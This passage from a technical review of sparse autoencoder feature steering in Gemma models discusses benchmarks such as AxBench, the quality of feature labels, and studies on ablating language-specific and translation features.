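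The examples are 70-token continuations sampled with some randomness from a fixed seed, so a weak intervention that turns baseball into soccer may only have altered one uncertain choice of token. The settings also penalised repeated words, which may help explain why the model moved on from tennis to other sports. The paper defines its coefficient in two different ways, once as a multiple of the feature's existing output and once as a multiple of its direction, so its intervention strengths are hard to compare with those in other studies.

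In an earlier test of 29 features, Anthropic found that coefficients between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's general ability. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect at all would also have passed this test.

### Features compared with prompts

Selected examples cannot show how well steering works in general. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, then gave the models ordinary instructions while steering them towards each concept. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

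The researchers also measured how well most of the methods detect the same concepts:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to do both) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
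| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A response that scores above zero on all three questions has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one response in six scored above zero on all three. With prompting, at least 45% did.

Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. This gap between detection and steering is even clearer for the probe, so the problem is not specific to SAEs. A probe's direction includes whatever helps separate two sets of texts, such as a negative weight on something that would otherwise cause errors, so adding that direction to the activations can change much more than the concept.

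The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage when a feature's label is wrong. The benchmark then scores the feature on how well it produces a concept it does not represent, while the other methods learn from examples of that concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the low scores.

### Better labels and better features

Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much the labels matter. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired, and looked for a tag that this share predicted with good precision and sensitivity. They then removed features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site.

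On several sites, these features steered about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, although prompting was still better. On the rating for including the concept, they scored nearly as high as prompting. This is good evidence that some features both detect a topic and produce it, but not that a typical feature does, because the method selects a few dozen pairs from 131,000 features, while AxBench used a broad sample of labels. The concepts were also easier. Prompting also scored higher on these simple tags, whereas the LoRA score came from the original, more awkward concepts.

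The filter for effect on the output uses a score from a 2025 study by Dana Arad and co-workers, which separates *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. This filter contributed only modestly to the improvement. Even without it, and with their old Neuronpedia labels, the chosen features steered better than random ones. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection did not bring better steering. The results probably differ because AxBench fixed the concept first and took the best feature available, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop every concept that had no good feature.

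*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found a weak link between how interpretable their features are and how well they steer, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs.

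### Suppressing French without removing it

A feature can have a strong, predictable effect and still have a misleading label. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines features in Gemma 3 that are specific to one language. Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's French output but did not impair its comprehension of French or its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

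The label "French" covers knowing, understanding and writing the language. It accurately describes when the feature fires, but "write in French" would better describe the feature's effect. The paper concludes that interventions of this kind change what a model tends to say, not what it knows, much as the model in the funeral example could still describe a coffin without using the word. If someone ablates a feature for a dangerous subject and then sees no dangerous output, the model may therefore still have the dangerous knowledge.

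The paper also concludes that understanding French and generating it are separate mechanisms. The result shows only that understanding French does not require this one feature. Understanding might still depend on several features that can substitute for each other, on an earlier layer, or on the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct, and generation could share some of these.

### One feature, many effects

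French production is a case where ablation has a clear overall effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature's effect stays the same from one text to the next. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, ablates one feature in up to 64 texts where it fires and records how the model's scores for every possible next token change. Each change is a vector. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are these vectors scaled to length 1, their average agreement is

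$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k ,$$

which is 1 if ablation always pushes the output in the same direction. When agreement is low, further tests look for other patterns, such as effects that all lie within a few dimensions.

The team studied three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group of features came from a task about which country a city is in. The other came from four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier sequence, applying an invented rule, or translating a word. The totals for the three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task that selected it, were:

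| Source of features | Cases | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No pattern assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 10,632 | 25 | 2,032 | 2,589 | 5,960 |
| Prompt-dependent tasks | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Another 26 city features fitted other patterns. Only about 0.2% of the city features and 1% of the others showed a single consistent direction. The exact shares depend on the method's cut-offs, and more than half of the cases in each group fitted none of its categories.

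A feature with a diffuse effect can still have a consistent function. For example, ablating a feature that perfectly copies the earlier word would lower the score for "apple" in one text and "car" in another. These effects are perpendicular, so their agreement is 0, although the feature does the same thing each time. Such a feature is important to the model's performance but useless for pushing the model towards a fixed topic. Hoang and colleagues confirmed that the features from the prompt-dependent tasks are important. In one task, ablating nine of them together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%.

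Ablating nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. So similarly active features can have very different effects, though these features may have fired on different texts for different reasons.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested more closely whether features that activate similarly also have similar effects, by searching Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 for features associated with translation. Twenty-two features appeared in all four of its search settings. Only one in each model behaved as a translation feature should, improving translations when amplified and worsening them when ablated. Most of the others for which the paper lists results changed a standard measure of translation quality by less than a point in either direction. Ablating one feature in layer 12 lowered the score by 8 to 15 points, so that feature was clearly necessary, but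 amplifying it also made translations slightly worse.
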